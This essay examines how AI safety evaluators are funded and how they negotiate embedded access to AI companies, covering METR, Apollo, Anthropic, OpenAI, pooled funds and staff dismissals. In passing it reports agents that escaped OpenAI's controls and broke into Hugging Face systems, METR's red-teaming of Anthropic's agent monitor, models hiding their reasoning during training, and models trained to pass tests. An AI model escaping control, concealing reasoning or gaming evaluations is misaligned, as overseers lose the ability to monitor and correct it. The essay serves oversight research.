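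FAR.AI limits its financial dependence on AI developers. Its consulting policy, published in *We are committed to transparency*, caps income from all for-profit AI developers together at 10 per cent of its annual revenue and commits it to disclosing the share. FAR.AI also turns down contracts that would stop it from publishing non-confidential insights. The cap protects its judgement, but confidentiality agreements often prevent it from publicly discussing its tests of unreleased models.

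The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) and AI Now refuse company money. According to IAPS's *Governance*, all of its funding comes from non-profit philanthropic organisations and individuals. AI Now has taken no corporate donations since mid-2022. Outsiders can check a refusal more easily than a percentage limit, and nobody has to argue about when a share becomes too large. Refusal suits institutes that write about companies better than it suits evaluators, whose work costs more and gives the company something of commercial value.

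A company grant can damage an institute's independence more than a fee of the same size. A fee puts pressure mainly on the one report it pays for, while a grant supports the whole institute, so anything the institute publishes could put the renewal at risk. Apollo's policy of taking contracts from the companies it evaluates but refusing grants and investments from them fits this reasoning.

Companies can also give up control of the money they provide, as Meta did for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about what users may post. Kalkar and colleagues describe how Meta set up an irrevocable trust, which initially received $130 million to cover six years. The trust holds the board members' contracts, and no one can end a contract without the trustees' consent, so Meta can't dismiss a member for an unwelcome decision. But Meta still has to keep adding money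 to the trust, and as the balance runs down, the people who depend on it have more reason to care about Meta's goodwill. An endowment large enough to support the board indefinitely would reduce that pressure.

A ban on for-profit money doesn't clearly cover a foundation that a company has set up, because the foundation is a non-profit. IAPS partly fills this gap by refusing any funding it believes could compromise its independence, which leaves the decision to its own judgement. FAR.AI's wording is tighter, because its 10 per cent cap includes charities that act on a developer's behalf.

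The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), which brings technology and policy people together on security problems, takes money from many kinds of source. Under its *Intellectual Independence Policy*, it accepts only donors who do not seek to influence its research, and it keeps control of the work they sponsor. These rules should stop a donor who demands changes to a draft, but a researcher could still guess what a sponsor would like to read. IST also publishes its donors and audited accounts, which is probably the more useful protection because a sceptical reader can look up who paid.

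Anthropic has described paying its evaluators directly as a temporary arrangement. When it announced that staff from Accenture's AI business would work inside Anthropic as evaluators, it said it would pay Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that funding should eventually come from pooled or government sources, CNBC reported. METR and other non-profits were also discussing pilots with Anthropic, which the non-profits would fund.

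### Gifts from company staff

A gift from an AI company's employee is harder to judge than one from the company itself. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a think tank that promotes outside audits of frontier developers, has accepted such gifts. Its co-founder, Miles Brundage, spent seven years at OpenAI, as Fortune (2026) noted when it reported the launch in January. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* reported that AVERI had raised $7.5 million by then, towards a target of $13 million to cover 14 staff. Its donors included Geoff Ralston, a former president of the start-up investor Y Combinator, and employees of leading AI companies.

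Brundage said that these employees knew "where the bodies are buried" and wanted more accountability. He may be right, since an engineer who gives her own money to a body that wants her employer audited is hardly acting on the company's orders. But AI companies often pay staff partly in shares, so the size of her next gift may depend on how well the company does. Employees of one company may also agree about which dangers deserve attention, and enough gifts from them could shift an institute's agenda without anyone intending it.

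AVERI also lists the AI Underwriting Company as a donor, and this firm's interest is more direct. Brundage expects insurers to become important in pushing AI companies towards audits, and a company that insures AI could gain from that. AVERI can accept the money, but readers of its proposals on insurance should know about the donation.

METR now bans donations from AI company employees, which it used to accept. Barnes earlier wrote that METR was open to donations from individual employees, provided that they weren't senior decision-makers and the total stayed below half of METR's funding. That limit was high enough that employees of a single company could have become METR's largest group of supporters.

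The ban may cost METR a lot of money. In *The Flood*, an essay mainly about campaign money, Leicht expects many AI company employees to become very rich as their companies go public, and to find few organisations ready to use their donations. METR has ruled out accepting that money just as the amount grows. The ban also does nothing about METR's personal ties to company staff, which are the subject of a separate dispute.

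An institute that accepts gifts from AI company employees can at least add them up by employer. Twenty gifts of $50,000 from one company's engineers come to $1 million, and a donor list with a high disclosure threshold might show none of them. The board should publish the total for each company, cap it, and refuse gifts from executives and from anyone whose work the institute is assessing.

### Foundations and governments

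Institutes that refuse company money usually turn to foundations, but few large ones are interested in AI safety. Epoch AI's *Funders* page lists more than $34 million from Coefficient Giving between March 2025 and October 2026. In *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), METR announced a grant of about $17 million, more than all the contributions it received that year.

Dependence on a foundation raises the same worries as dependence on a company. The payer has strong opinions, provides a large share of the income, and may not renew its funding. A foundation has less reason than a company to want a particular test result, but it can greatly affect which topics institutes study. If it thinks one danger matters far more than the rest, the institutes it supports will hire people to study that danger.

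The terms of a grant affect how much control the funder gets. Most of Coefficient Giving's money to Epoch AI in October 2026 was general support, which Epoch can spend on whatever it thinks important. An earlier grant of $2.74 million was for a public tracker of data centres, so the topic was fixed in advance, although Epoch may well have proposed it. General support over several years lets an institute set more of its own agenda. It also helps if grants from different foundations end in different years, because the institute then never needs all of them to renew at once.

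An institute with many donors can be less independent than it looks. METR names a fairly broad range of donors: individuals, foundations, pooled philanthropic funds and donors who followed the recommendations of the Survival and Flourishing Fund. But when several donors follow the same adviser, a change in that adviser's recommendations could end all of their gifts. An institute should therefore group its funding by who decides where it goes, and limit the share that any one decision-maker controls.

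METR has a grant from the British AI Security Institute and a contract to help the European AI Office work out how to assess the danger of losing control of AI systems. It describes the contract as a small part of its income. Government money carries its own risks. A ministry will tend to commission work on the risks it already worries about, and it may also have failings that an evaluator would notice. After an election, a new minister may cancel the programme.

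An institute's right to publish should therefore apply to government contracts as well as company ones. An institute can also take work from more than one government, as METR does, so that its future doesn't depend on one country's election.

### Free computing

Even an evaluator that takes no money from companies may depend on them for computing. Developers charge for their models by the token, a small chunk of text, and a thorough test can use a great many. METR, one such evaluator, uses what it calls "significant free tokens" for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Barnes acknowledged that this was one of METR's conflicting incentives, since several companies gave it free access even when it was not evaluating their models.

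A developer that gives METR free tokens could raise METR's costs by withdrawing them, even if it has never given METR money. Free tokens may also affect what researchers study, because projects that use the donor's models are cheaper. To its credit, METR discloses the arrangement, but its funding statement doesn't give the dollar value. An institute could calculate the value of each company's tokens from its public prices, publish it and count it towards any limit on company support.

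An evaluator could also pay for some of its computing with money from other sources. Coefficient Giving gave Epoch AI $600,000 for this purpose in July 2026. With such a budget, an evaluator can continue its research after a dispute with a developer. But it still needs the developer's consent to test a model before release, because it can't buy access to a model that isn't on sale.

### The Gujarat trial

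Most evidence on payment and independence compares people who chose their own payment arrangements. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a trial in the Indian state of Gujarat that assigned those arrangements at random.

Certain factories in Gujarat had to hire a private auditor to measure their pollution and report to the state regulator. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. In an experiment with 473 of these factories, researchers left about half under this system and made several changes at once for the rest. They assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool, and had an independent team repeat the measurements at some factories. In the second year, they also paid auditors more for accurate reports.

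Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of factories exceeded the legal limit for particles in the air, when the true figure was 59 per cent. Many of the readings they reported fell just below the limit. Auditors working under the new rules were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. The factories they audited then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average.

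The researchers changed several things at once in the Gujarat trial, so its results don't show how much each change contributed. Central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements. The trial therefore doesn't prove that a fund would succeed if it paid evaluators but never checked their work.

The main lesson from India probably applies to AI too. Auditors report more honestly when the company can't choose or reward them and when someone may repeat their work. AI evaluators face the same pressure because they also want the next job. But three features of the Indian setting made the problem easier to fix, and AI lacks them.

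AI evaluation has no measure as settled as a pollution reading, which a second team can check. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the loss of control of AI systems, told NPR that it was very hard to learn much from a test beyond the specific settings in which it was run. Two honest evaluators could therefore reach different results. Repeat tests would still catch an evaluator that ignored its own plan or left out a bad result, but paying a bonus for accuracy would be risky when nobody is sure of the right answer.

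Gujarat also had enough auditors to assign them at random. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) estimates that dedicated non-profits and government institutes have perhaps a few hundred full-time staff working on the safety evaluation of frontier AI. If only two groups can test a model for biological dangers, choosing between them at random does little. The factories also had to have an audit, whereas most AI developers can still decline one. Illinois will require annual audits of large developers from 2028, but elsewhere a company that dislikes its assigned evaluator may withdraw.

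### How a pooled fund would work

A pooled fund collects money from many payers and distributes it through a separate body, so that no company pays its own assessor. Koivula and Tlaie propose a pooled AI Assessment Fund that companies could start voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues propose a compulsory pooled fund for independent verification organisations (IVOs), which are private expert bodies that a government designates or licenses to check AI systems or developers against stated criteria. Both proposals can be compared with the Health Effects Institute, which already operates.

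| | AI Assessment Fund (proposed) | IVO fund (proposed) | Health Effects Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Leading AI companies, perhaps with philanthropists | AI companies, under a law | The EPA and car makers |
| How much | About 0.05% of a company's capital spending on general-purpose AI | A fee that rises with the amount of work | In its early years, about $3 million a year from each side |
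| Who manages the money | An independent non-profit | A separately governed fund administrator | The institute, under its own board |
| Who picks the assessors or researchers | The fund | An allocation committee | A research committee |

Under the voluntary plan, a company that spent $40 billion on general-purpose AI would pay $20 million. Koivula and Tlaie chose a percentage so that the fund would grow with the industry, and they compare the payments with what large American companies pay for financial audits. A company could partly decide which of its spending counts as general-purpose AI, so the fund would need its own definition. The Frontier Model Forum would bring together the first companies and provide the first money. The independent non-profit would then set the standards for assessors, select and pay them, and rotate them so that none stayed with one company too long.

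Kalkar and colleagues describe the compulsory version in more detail. The company pays its fee in advance. The fund administrator then invites bids from IVOs already approved by a designation body, which takes no part in assigning the work. Each bidder submits a plan of the tests it would run. A committee whose members serve fixed terms and declare their conflicts first checks whether each plan is technically adequate. It compares prices only among the plans that pass, so a cheap but careless bid can't win. If several IVOs pass, the committee can rotate the work among them.

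The company can object that an assigned IVO has a documented conflict of interest or lacks a necessary qualification, but it can't ask for one it prefers. The administrator pays the IVO as it completes agreed stages of the work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for a longer list of failures, since either bonus would distort the report. The fund also keeps a reserve for repeat tests, which neither the companies nor the original evaluator can veto. These tests are the closest equivalent to the follow-up measurements in Gujarat.

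The Health Effects Institute shows that an industry can pay for research without controlling it. But the institute studied the effects of pollution from cars in general, not whether a particular manufacturer's new model passed. An AI fund would pay for assessments of its funders' own products. This sharper conflict of interest is why so much of both proposals is about who picks the assessor.

Pooling frees an evaluator from dependence on one company but not on the industry, and rival developers may all prefer gentler tests. If the fund is voluntary, developers can pay less after a bad year. A compulsory fund reduces that risk, but its administrator would become almost the only customer for the country's evaluators. An evaluator that offended the administrator could lose nearly all its work at once. Published rules, appeals and some income from outside the fund would make that less likely.

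Much of what these proposals need doesn't exist, including the designation body and the fund administrator, as Kalkar and colleagues say. Brundage and colleagues don't recommend any one payment method because there is little evidence on how the alternatives perform. They ask for progress by the end of 2026 and see particular promise in insurers, who lose money if an auditor underestimates a risk. That incentive looks sound for losses that insurers would cover, but it is weaker for a catastrophe too large for any insurer to cover.

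### Testing a $10 million budget

Until a pooled fund exists, an institute has to manage its own mix of payers. A hypothetical evaluator with an annual income of $10 million might receive $1.2 million (12 per cent) in fees from one developer and the rest from foundations.

Brundage and colleagues explain that in other fields, a client typically counts as a possible threat to an auditor's independence once it provides 10 or 15 per cent of the firm's annual fees. As a share of the evaluator's total income, this developer's payments reach the 10 per cent threshold but not the 15 per cent one. But the thresholds refer to fees, and the developer provides all of those because it is the evaluator's only paying client. Measuring against total income makes more sense for a non-profit, provided that the other income is secure.

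| Change to the example | Developer's share of income |
|---|---|
| No change | 12% |
| Count $400,000 of free tokens as income | 15.4% |
| Lose a $3 million foundation grant | 17.1% |
| Raise $2 million more from other donors | 10% |

The free tokens put the evaluator over the looser threshold even though the developer has paid nothing more. Losing the foundation grant puts it further over, although its dealings with the developer have not changed. The evaluator should therefore recalculate the figure whenever a large grant starts or ends.

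Suppose a second developer pays $500,000, replacing the same amount of foundation money. The largest client still provides 12 per cent, but developers together now provide 17 per cent. FAR.AI's rule would apply to the combined figure, which is the better measure when the evaluator's findings could affect the whole industry, for example in a report on whether current safety tests work.

Brundage and colleagues suggest that AI may need a higher threshold than other fields because evaluators have so few frontier developers to work for. They may be right in practice, and they add that an evaluator could find clients outside the frontier companies. But losing a client is worse for an evaluator that has few possible clients. A higher threshold would let more evaluators operate, but it wouldn't make them more independent, so it should come with stronger protection elsewhere.

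The most useful protection for this evaluator is being able to operate without the developer's fees. If each member of staff costs $240,000 a year, those fees pay for five people. A reserve of $1.2 million would keep them employed for a year if a quarrel ended the contract, giving the evaluator time to find them other work. With that reserve in place, the board could accept the contract, publish the developer's 12 per cent share and the value of the tokens, and set a date for bringing the share below 10 per cent.

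The evaluator should then run the same test on its foundations. A foundation that gives $5 million provides half the evaluator's income, more than four times the developer's share. The reserve would replace that money for less than three months. Adding a second large foundation would probably do more for the evaluator's independence than giving up the developer's funding.

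## Agreeing the terms of access to a company's systems and staff

An evaluator with secure funding still needs an AI company's permission to look inside it. Their agreement sets out which systems and people the evaluator can reach, how long the evaluator can stay and what it may publish. Before 2026, most agreements covered only testing a model from outside. That year Anthropic and OpenAI began letting evaluators into their offices, and people began arguing publicly about the terms.

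### What outside testing misses

Most evaluators have tested models through an application programming interface (API), which lets an outside program send requests to a model and receive its answers. Evaluators can learn a good deal this way, for example by giving the model hacking tasks and counting how many it completes, or by trying to talk it past its safeguards. Since GPT-4, OpenAI has let outside groups test early versions of its models before release. For GPT-5, the tests covered long tasks done without human help, deception, laboratory planning and cyberattacks.

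But an API reveals very little about how the company itself uses the model. Developers use their most capable models, sometimes before release, to write code, run experiments and train other models. The danger depends on what those models can reach on the company's network, which of their actions the company monitors and who reads the alerts. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) argue in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper led by GovAI, that outsiders often can't judge these things remotely. A developer could build a copy of its internal systems for an evaluator to test, but the real systems keep changing, and the evaluator would struggle to check that the copy was accurate.

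Testing only the finished model can also miss a hidden aim that showed in the model's reasoning partway through training, because the model may have since learned to conceal that reasoning.

Documents and interviews partly fill these gaps. When METR reviewed an Anthropic risk report in 2025, Anthropic gave it internal documents, written answers and interviews with key employees. An evaluator with this kind of access can spot a weak argument, but it has to trust that the company sent the right documents and answered honestly.

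In an embedded assessment, outsiders get access similar to employees' to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, usually while working in its offices. They can test a safeguard while it is running, ask the engineer who built it how it works, and compare the answer with the written policy. Working on site can also be safer for the developer, because it can control what leaves its building and doesn't have to give evaluators remote login details that someone could steal.

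If evaluators work on company laptops, the developer may be able to see their tests and later train a model to pass them. *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) argues that outside evaluation must protect the evaluator's privacy as well as the developer's, and explores cryptographic and hardware tools that might do this. A simpler precaution is for evaluators to keep some tests off the company's machines and save them for the released model.

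The two sides may also want different things from an assessment. The Frontier Model Forum (2025), the developers' own association, describes third-party assessments as a way to confirm a developer's evaluations or safety claims, bring in independent methods and supplement the developer's expertise. Charnock and colleagues also want evaluators to find problems that nobody thought to ask about. To confirm a claim, an evaluator needs the evidence behind it. To look for unknown problems, the evaluator also needs the right to change direction during the assessment, which is harder to write into a contract.

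### Seven questions for the contract

Charnock and colleagues set out seven questions that a developer and an evaluator should settle before starting. They focus on the developer's own use of AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision. Their answers draw on two short engagements and on inspection in industries such as banking and nuclear power. No one has yet tested the answers together, so an institution should use them as an opening position in negotiations.

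| Question | Options | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Scope: what can evaluators examine? | Monitoring of internal agents; the agents' security controls and permissions; model alignment (whether models pursue the aims their developers intended) | All three, as a minimum |
| Information: how do they gather it? | From systems, staff or documents | All three, with the access of comparable employees |
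| Duration: how long do they stay? | A fixed period; until they have answered agreed questions; continuously | Continuously |
| Timing: when do they come? | When the developer chooses; on a schedule; after agreed events; unannounced | Continuous presence, with targeted investigations after serious incidents or major changes |
| Terms: what does the contract cover? | Access rights; security; independence; legal protection | All four, agreed in advance |
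| Disclosure: what does the public learn? | Nothing; that a review took place; a summary; a detailed report | A detailed report at least every three months |
| Escalation: who hears about serious problems? | No set procedure; a senior employee; the board or another oversight body; a government body | A senior employee, then the board; later also government, for grave problems that the company leaves unresolved |

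Each area an outside assessment might cover presents different difficulties. METR has shown that outsiders can assess monitoring, but the results go out of date as the company changes its systems. Charnock and colleagues know of no trial of an outside assessment of security controls, and a developer may hesitate to share details that would help an attacker. Work on alignment can require expensive experiments and people as skilled as the company's senior researchers. A small evaluator would probably do better to examine one area properly and state that it left out the others.

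Evaluators need several sources of information so they can check one against another. But testing live systems can set off false alarms or disrupt work, and interviews take up staff time and may reveal unrelated secrets. Employees may also censor themselves, or move sensitive discussions to channels the evaluators can't see. Documents carry a legal risk, because a court may order their disclosure once the company has shared them. A US court made the bank Capital One hand over a consultant's report on a data breach. Charnock and colleagues would still have developers grant any relevant request by default and explain any refusal to the evaluator.

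A fixed period of access lets both sides plan, but it may end just as the evaluators discover something unexpected. A flexible period avoids this, although the two sides may disagree about when the evaluators have enough evidence. Continuous presence lets evaluators check that a fix still works months later, but it ties up staff permanently, and people who share an office for a year may become reluctant to criticise one another. Colleagues outside the company can review the embedded team's findings to counter this reluctance.

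The supply of evaluators may limit continuous assessment more than the companies' objections do. METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so a team of six at one developer takes more than a tenth of them. Charnock and colleagues accept periodic visits as a temporary arrangement for evaluators who can't stay permanently.

The timing of those visits affects what evaluators see. A developer that decides when to invite evaluators can wait until it expects good results, while a fixed schedule gives it time to tidy up. If visits follow agreed events, such as a failed safeguard, the evaluator depends on the company to report them. Nuclear and food inspectors make unannounced visits to see normal conditions, but an AI evaluator may need vetting, a company laptop and supervision, which are hard to arrange without warning. An embedded team already has these, so it can make spot checks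 more easily.

### Independence and legal protection

The AI Evaluator Forum, which produced the AEF-1 standard for third-party evaluation, has set minimum conditions for credible work of this kind. As Charnock and colleagues summarise them, evaluators should keep full editorial control over their reports, disclose and manage conflicts of interest, have no significant commercial ties to the developer, and accept no payment or other reward that depends on what they find.

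An outsider can check some of these conditions from a contract and a list of funders. Editorial control is harder to check this way because it matters most when the evaluator wants to publish something the developer strongly objects to, so the contract should specify who approves the final text.

Charnock and colleagues suggest two further protections used in other industries. Evaluators could rotate between developers, and they could wait before joining a company they have assessed. Certain senior bank examiners in the United States must wait a year before taking paid work from a bank they supervised. But rotation means new people must learn the company's systems, and a waiting period could put off recruits in a field where many potential employers are AI developers. Charnock and colleagues would not exclude everyone with past ties to a developer, because too few experts would remain.

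An evaluator also needs a safe harbour, a contractual promise that the developer won't take legal action over good-faith work within the agreed scope. Without one, evaluators may avoid aggressive tests or soften their conclusions. The developer can reasonably ask the evaluator to tell it about any court order for the evaluator's records, so that it can seek confidential treatment.

Security rules that go too far can undermine evaluators' independence. Escorts, activity logs and limits on copying may persuade a nervous company to open more of its systems. But if the company also controls the evaluators' notes, the evaluators may have trouble proving later what they saw.

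### Publication, redaction and escalation

A publication right is an evaluator's contractual freedom to publish its findings without the company's approval. The contract has to define how far redaction, the removal of specified confidential material before publication, limits that freedom.

A private report can help the company fix a fault, but it doesn't inform the public. Announcing only that a review took place may be worse, because it can falsely reassure people. A summary gives the public the conclusions but doesn't let them judge the evidence. A detailed report lets them judge it, but takes more work and gives both sides more to argue about. It may also expose weaknesses that attackers could use, so some redaction is legitimate.

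Amodei's September essay, which Charnock and colleagues cite, proposed four grounds for redaction: security, legal privilege, commercial sensitivity and the confidentiality of third parties. It ruled out removing a finding just for being unfavourable. The commercial ground needs a tight definition, because nearly any embarrassing fact about a product could affect its sales.

Some contracts could also include an exit clause, which lets the developer block the findings as long as the public learns that the assessment took place. An evaluator that accepts such a clause has no real right to publish. Charnock and colleagues note that the clause might encourage companies to take part, but they want guarantees that developers can't block findings.

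Publication may be too slow for a dangerous fault, so the contract also needs a procedure for escalating it. Without one, a serious finding may stay with the team that caused the problem. A senior safety employee can act quickly but may lack the power to stop an expensive project. The board has that power, if it is independent enough to use it. Government may be able to compel action, but reporting to it could deter developers from taking part while participation is voluntary, so Charnock and colleagues treat government reporting as a later step.

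### The first two engagements

METR carried out the first embedded assessment of a frontier developer and announced it in March 2026. One METR staff member spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking part of the system that monitors the company's internal agents. The exercise revealed several previously unknown weaknesses, and Anthropic repaired one within 24 hours of hearing about it.

METR wrote a 26-page report and gave Anthropic all of it. Only some METR staff received a copy, and theirs was redacted, according to 4o4 AI. This made it harder for colleagues outside the project to check the work. METR's public account describes no formal procedure to follow if Anthropic declined to fix a fault. Anthropic's quick repair was encouraging, but it shows only that the company cooperated this time.

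METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) also drew on the exercise. The four participating companies approved which of their non-public information could appear, but METR did not need their approval for its conclusions. The report left out some supporting material without marking the omissions, so readers couldn't tell exactly where evidence was missing.

The second engagement began after agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their controls in July 2026 and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and software. In July and August, OpenAI let METR and Redwood Research investigate the agents' behaviour. CNBC reported that METR supplied two employees and a contractor. The investigators planned two days on site but spent six, because they found gaps in the information for early drafts and OpenAI agreed to further visits.

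The report showed the scale of the attack and how far the agents had departed from what OpenAI wanted. But the investigators could not question the model involved or directly access the relevant infrastructure data. They had about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message board entries, and they estimated that the transcripts were missing around a tenth of the agents' activity. They gave much of the reading to other AI agents, which were often unreliable, and the AI-assisted analysis cost about $400,000 in API credits.

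OpenAI could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the scope and terms. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that the published report was still detailed and explained how much the redactions mattered. OpenAI allowed more disclosure than it had to. An evaluator can't count on this from a company that is facing a lawsuit or about to sell shares.

### Anthropic's terms and OpenAI's terms

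Negotiations over longer engagements became difficult in the autumn. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets. A person familiar with the negotiations told Reuters that Anthropic then became more open in the talks. On 14 October, METR proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff, timely publication, and openness about redactions and limits on access. Anthropic announced its agreement with METR the next day.

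On 16 November, OpenAI signed agreements with four evaluators, including Apollo Research. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI and often criticises OpenAI, quotes Apollo's account of the terms of its agreement in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026).

| Clause | Anthropic with METR (October 2026) | OpenAI with Apollo (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| People | Six METR employees | A team of six |
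| Duration | Reuters gives no end date; Amodei had pledged ongoing access | Four months |
| Access | Company hardware, office space and systems roughly equal to those of Anthropic's risk assessment teams | Selected models and training checkpoints, relevant data and records, monitoring systems and researchers |
| Publication | Anthropic can't veto METR's findings | Apollo will publish two reports |
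| Grounds for redaction | Narrow categories, including customer data, legally privileged information and certain details of model architecture | Confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable |
| Right to describe redactions | METR can publicly dispute them without revealing what Anthropic removed | Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them |
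| What employees say | Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR as they would with colleagues working on alignment risks | Apollo needs OpenAI's formal attestation or independent proof before publishing information from staff discussions |

The two teams are the same size, but METR's remit is much wider. Apollo has the specific task of assessing whether models could secretly work against their developer's intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Six people may manage that in four months. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs doubted that six could audit a whole frontier developer. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he criticised Anthropic's comparison with bank examiners because large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow practices established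 over decades.

His objection is fair, though the number of people isn't all that matters. The US nuclear regulator stations at least two resident inspectors at each plant, but they have legal authority and examine a technology that changes much more slowly. METR will have to choose what to leave out. Soni reports in *Anthropic accorde à un évaluateur externe de METR un accès* that METR has promised to describe the scope, access and other limits of its work.

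Anthropic's grounds for redaction look narrower than OpenAI's. A developer can call almost anything unpublished "confidential information", so the main restraint on OpenAI is the rule against removing a finding merely because it is unfavourable. OpenAI could still remove the evidence for an unwelcome conclusion and leave the conclusion itself. Apollo could then tell readers how the redaction affected its argument, but they would have to take the conclusion on trust.

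The restriction on model architecture, the way a developer has built its model, could matter a great deal at Anthropic. Reuters lists architecture among the things METR will not see, but CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* says Anthropic may redact "certain model architecture details". This difference matters because METR can take unpublished details into account only if it has seen them. Evaluators might need to know about a new architecture to judge whether people can still follow a model's reasoning. A person familiar with past negotiations told Reuters that developers' most valuable secrets can also be relevant to a model's risks.

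The two agreements differ most in their clauses on employees' statements. In a hypothetical case, an OpenAI engineer tells Apollo that managers ignored a warning from a monitoring system. If Apollo finds the warning and the managers' decision in the logs, it can publish the finding, subject to redaction. If the logs are incomplete, Apollo must ask OpenAI to confirm the engineer's account. If OpenAI declines, Apollo may report only that OpenAI declined and how this limits the conclusions.

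OpenAI has some reason for such a rule, since employees can be mistaken and an evaluator shouldn't publish gossip as fact. But much of what staff know is not written down, which is a main reason to interview them. A request for attestation might also reveal to the company who had spoken. An evaluator could lower that risk by asking for the records behind a claim, or by asking several teams the same question.

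### Anthropic's three tiers

METR's terms don't apply to everyone who evaluates Anthropic. According to Reuters, the company is setting up three tiers of evaluators. Those in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact material, but they may publicly challenge its decisions. Evaluators in the third tier also get employee-like access, and their publication rights are similar to those in the second. METR was the only evaluator in the third tier in October.

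SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological dangers, is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and has published a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards.

A trial period makes sense when neither side has worked this way before. But during the trial, the company can block an evaluator's report while the evaluator is hoping for promotion to a higher tier. Anthropic could reduce that pressure by publishing what an evaluator must do to move up, such as meeting certain security standards. Until then, readers need to know the tier of every evaluator that Anthropic cites, because a favourable report from a first-tier evaluator needed the company's approval.

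The company also chooses its evaluators in every tier. Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude* reports that evaluators must be independent of the developer, for instance by holding no shares in it and taking no funding from it. This condition seems to conflict with Anthropic's decision to pay Accenture directly, unless Anthropic relaxes it for some partners.

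### OpenAI's agreements and Altman's pledge

On 12 September 2026, after Amodei had committed Anthropic to embedded evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. The November agreements were more limited, offering evaluators "some of the same internal resources our researchers use" (quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), depending on what each evaluation needed.

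OpenAI called this access deep and described the agreements as a first phase, with more embedded work to follow. It also said the agreements supported its commitments under the voluntary White House Accord, which it had signed in September. In its view, the arrangements should depend on the question, because some investigations need long periods on site with sensitive systems, while others can rely mainly on a released model or public documents.

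Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators and thought their projects were valuable, but argued that the terms fell short of Altman's pledge. He thought it telling that OpenAI mentioned the accord but not the pledge. He also reported that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable and that others criticised the limits on access.

The critics are right about the wording of the pledge. An employee on a risk team can follow a problem into another part of the company, but an evaluator with a list of selected materials has to ask first. But one advantage of OpenAI's plan over Anthropic's is that several groups with different methods will examine its models. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for good results. METR can set its own priorities within that run and the agreed limits on access.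 Transluce, a non-profit evaluator, will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests.

The fourth agreement is closer to a service for OpenAI. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and correct its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will also publish what it learns. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work and cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, an idea Goodfire reportedly turned down. Even so, a possible sale of that size is the sort of commercial tie that an evaluator should disclose under the AI Evaluator Forum's conditions. Goodfire can do useful safety work for OpenAI, but the public shouldn't count that work as independent assurance.

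### The dismissals at OpenAI

Between Altman's pledge and the November agreements, OpenAI dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety. Balesni and Korbak link their dismissals to their contact with outside evaluators. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) sets out the competing accounts.

Korbak was the technical contact for METR and Redwood during the Hugging Face investigation. He wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He disputed OpenAI's explanation and believed the real reason was his warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think.

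Balesni said that OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked the company's intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She said she had once needed access to the inbox for work and had been unable to get IT staff to revoke it.

OpenAI denied dismissing anyone for raising safety concerns. It said that all three employees had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the misconduct went beyond their dealings with an outside evaluator. According to Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders referred to "a significant breach of trust" that the employees' public letter did not mention. They did not describe the breach, explaining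 that OpenAI generally keeps employment matters private. METR declined to comment.

An outsider can't tell from these statements who is right. An employer may have good reasons to keep an investigation confidential, and dismissed employees have an interest in having their own version believed. Balesni and Korbak had worried that OpenAI would use the dismissals as an excuse to pull back from METR. That had not happened by November, and OpenAI had instead signed an agreement with METR.

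The effect of the dismissals on other staff is harder to see. CNBC reported that Balesni said former colleagues feared the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, employees who don't know those grounds can't tell which conversations are safe. Some will avoid evaluators, so evaluators will learn less from the same formal access.

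### Protecting the people involved

Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* reports that the three former employees asked OpenAI for clear rules on how staff may work with outside safety organisations. A company should publish such rules internally before evaluators arrive, stating which subjects are open, which are closed, and who can settle a doubtful case. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic encouraged employees to share information with METR as they would with colleagues on the alignment team. This is a useful default, provided employees also know exactly which details of model architecture are closed.

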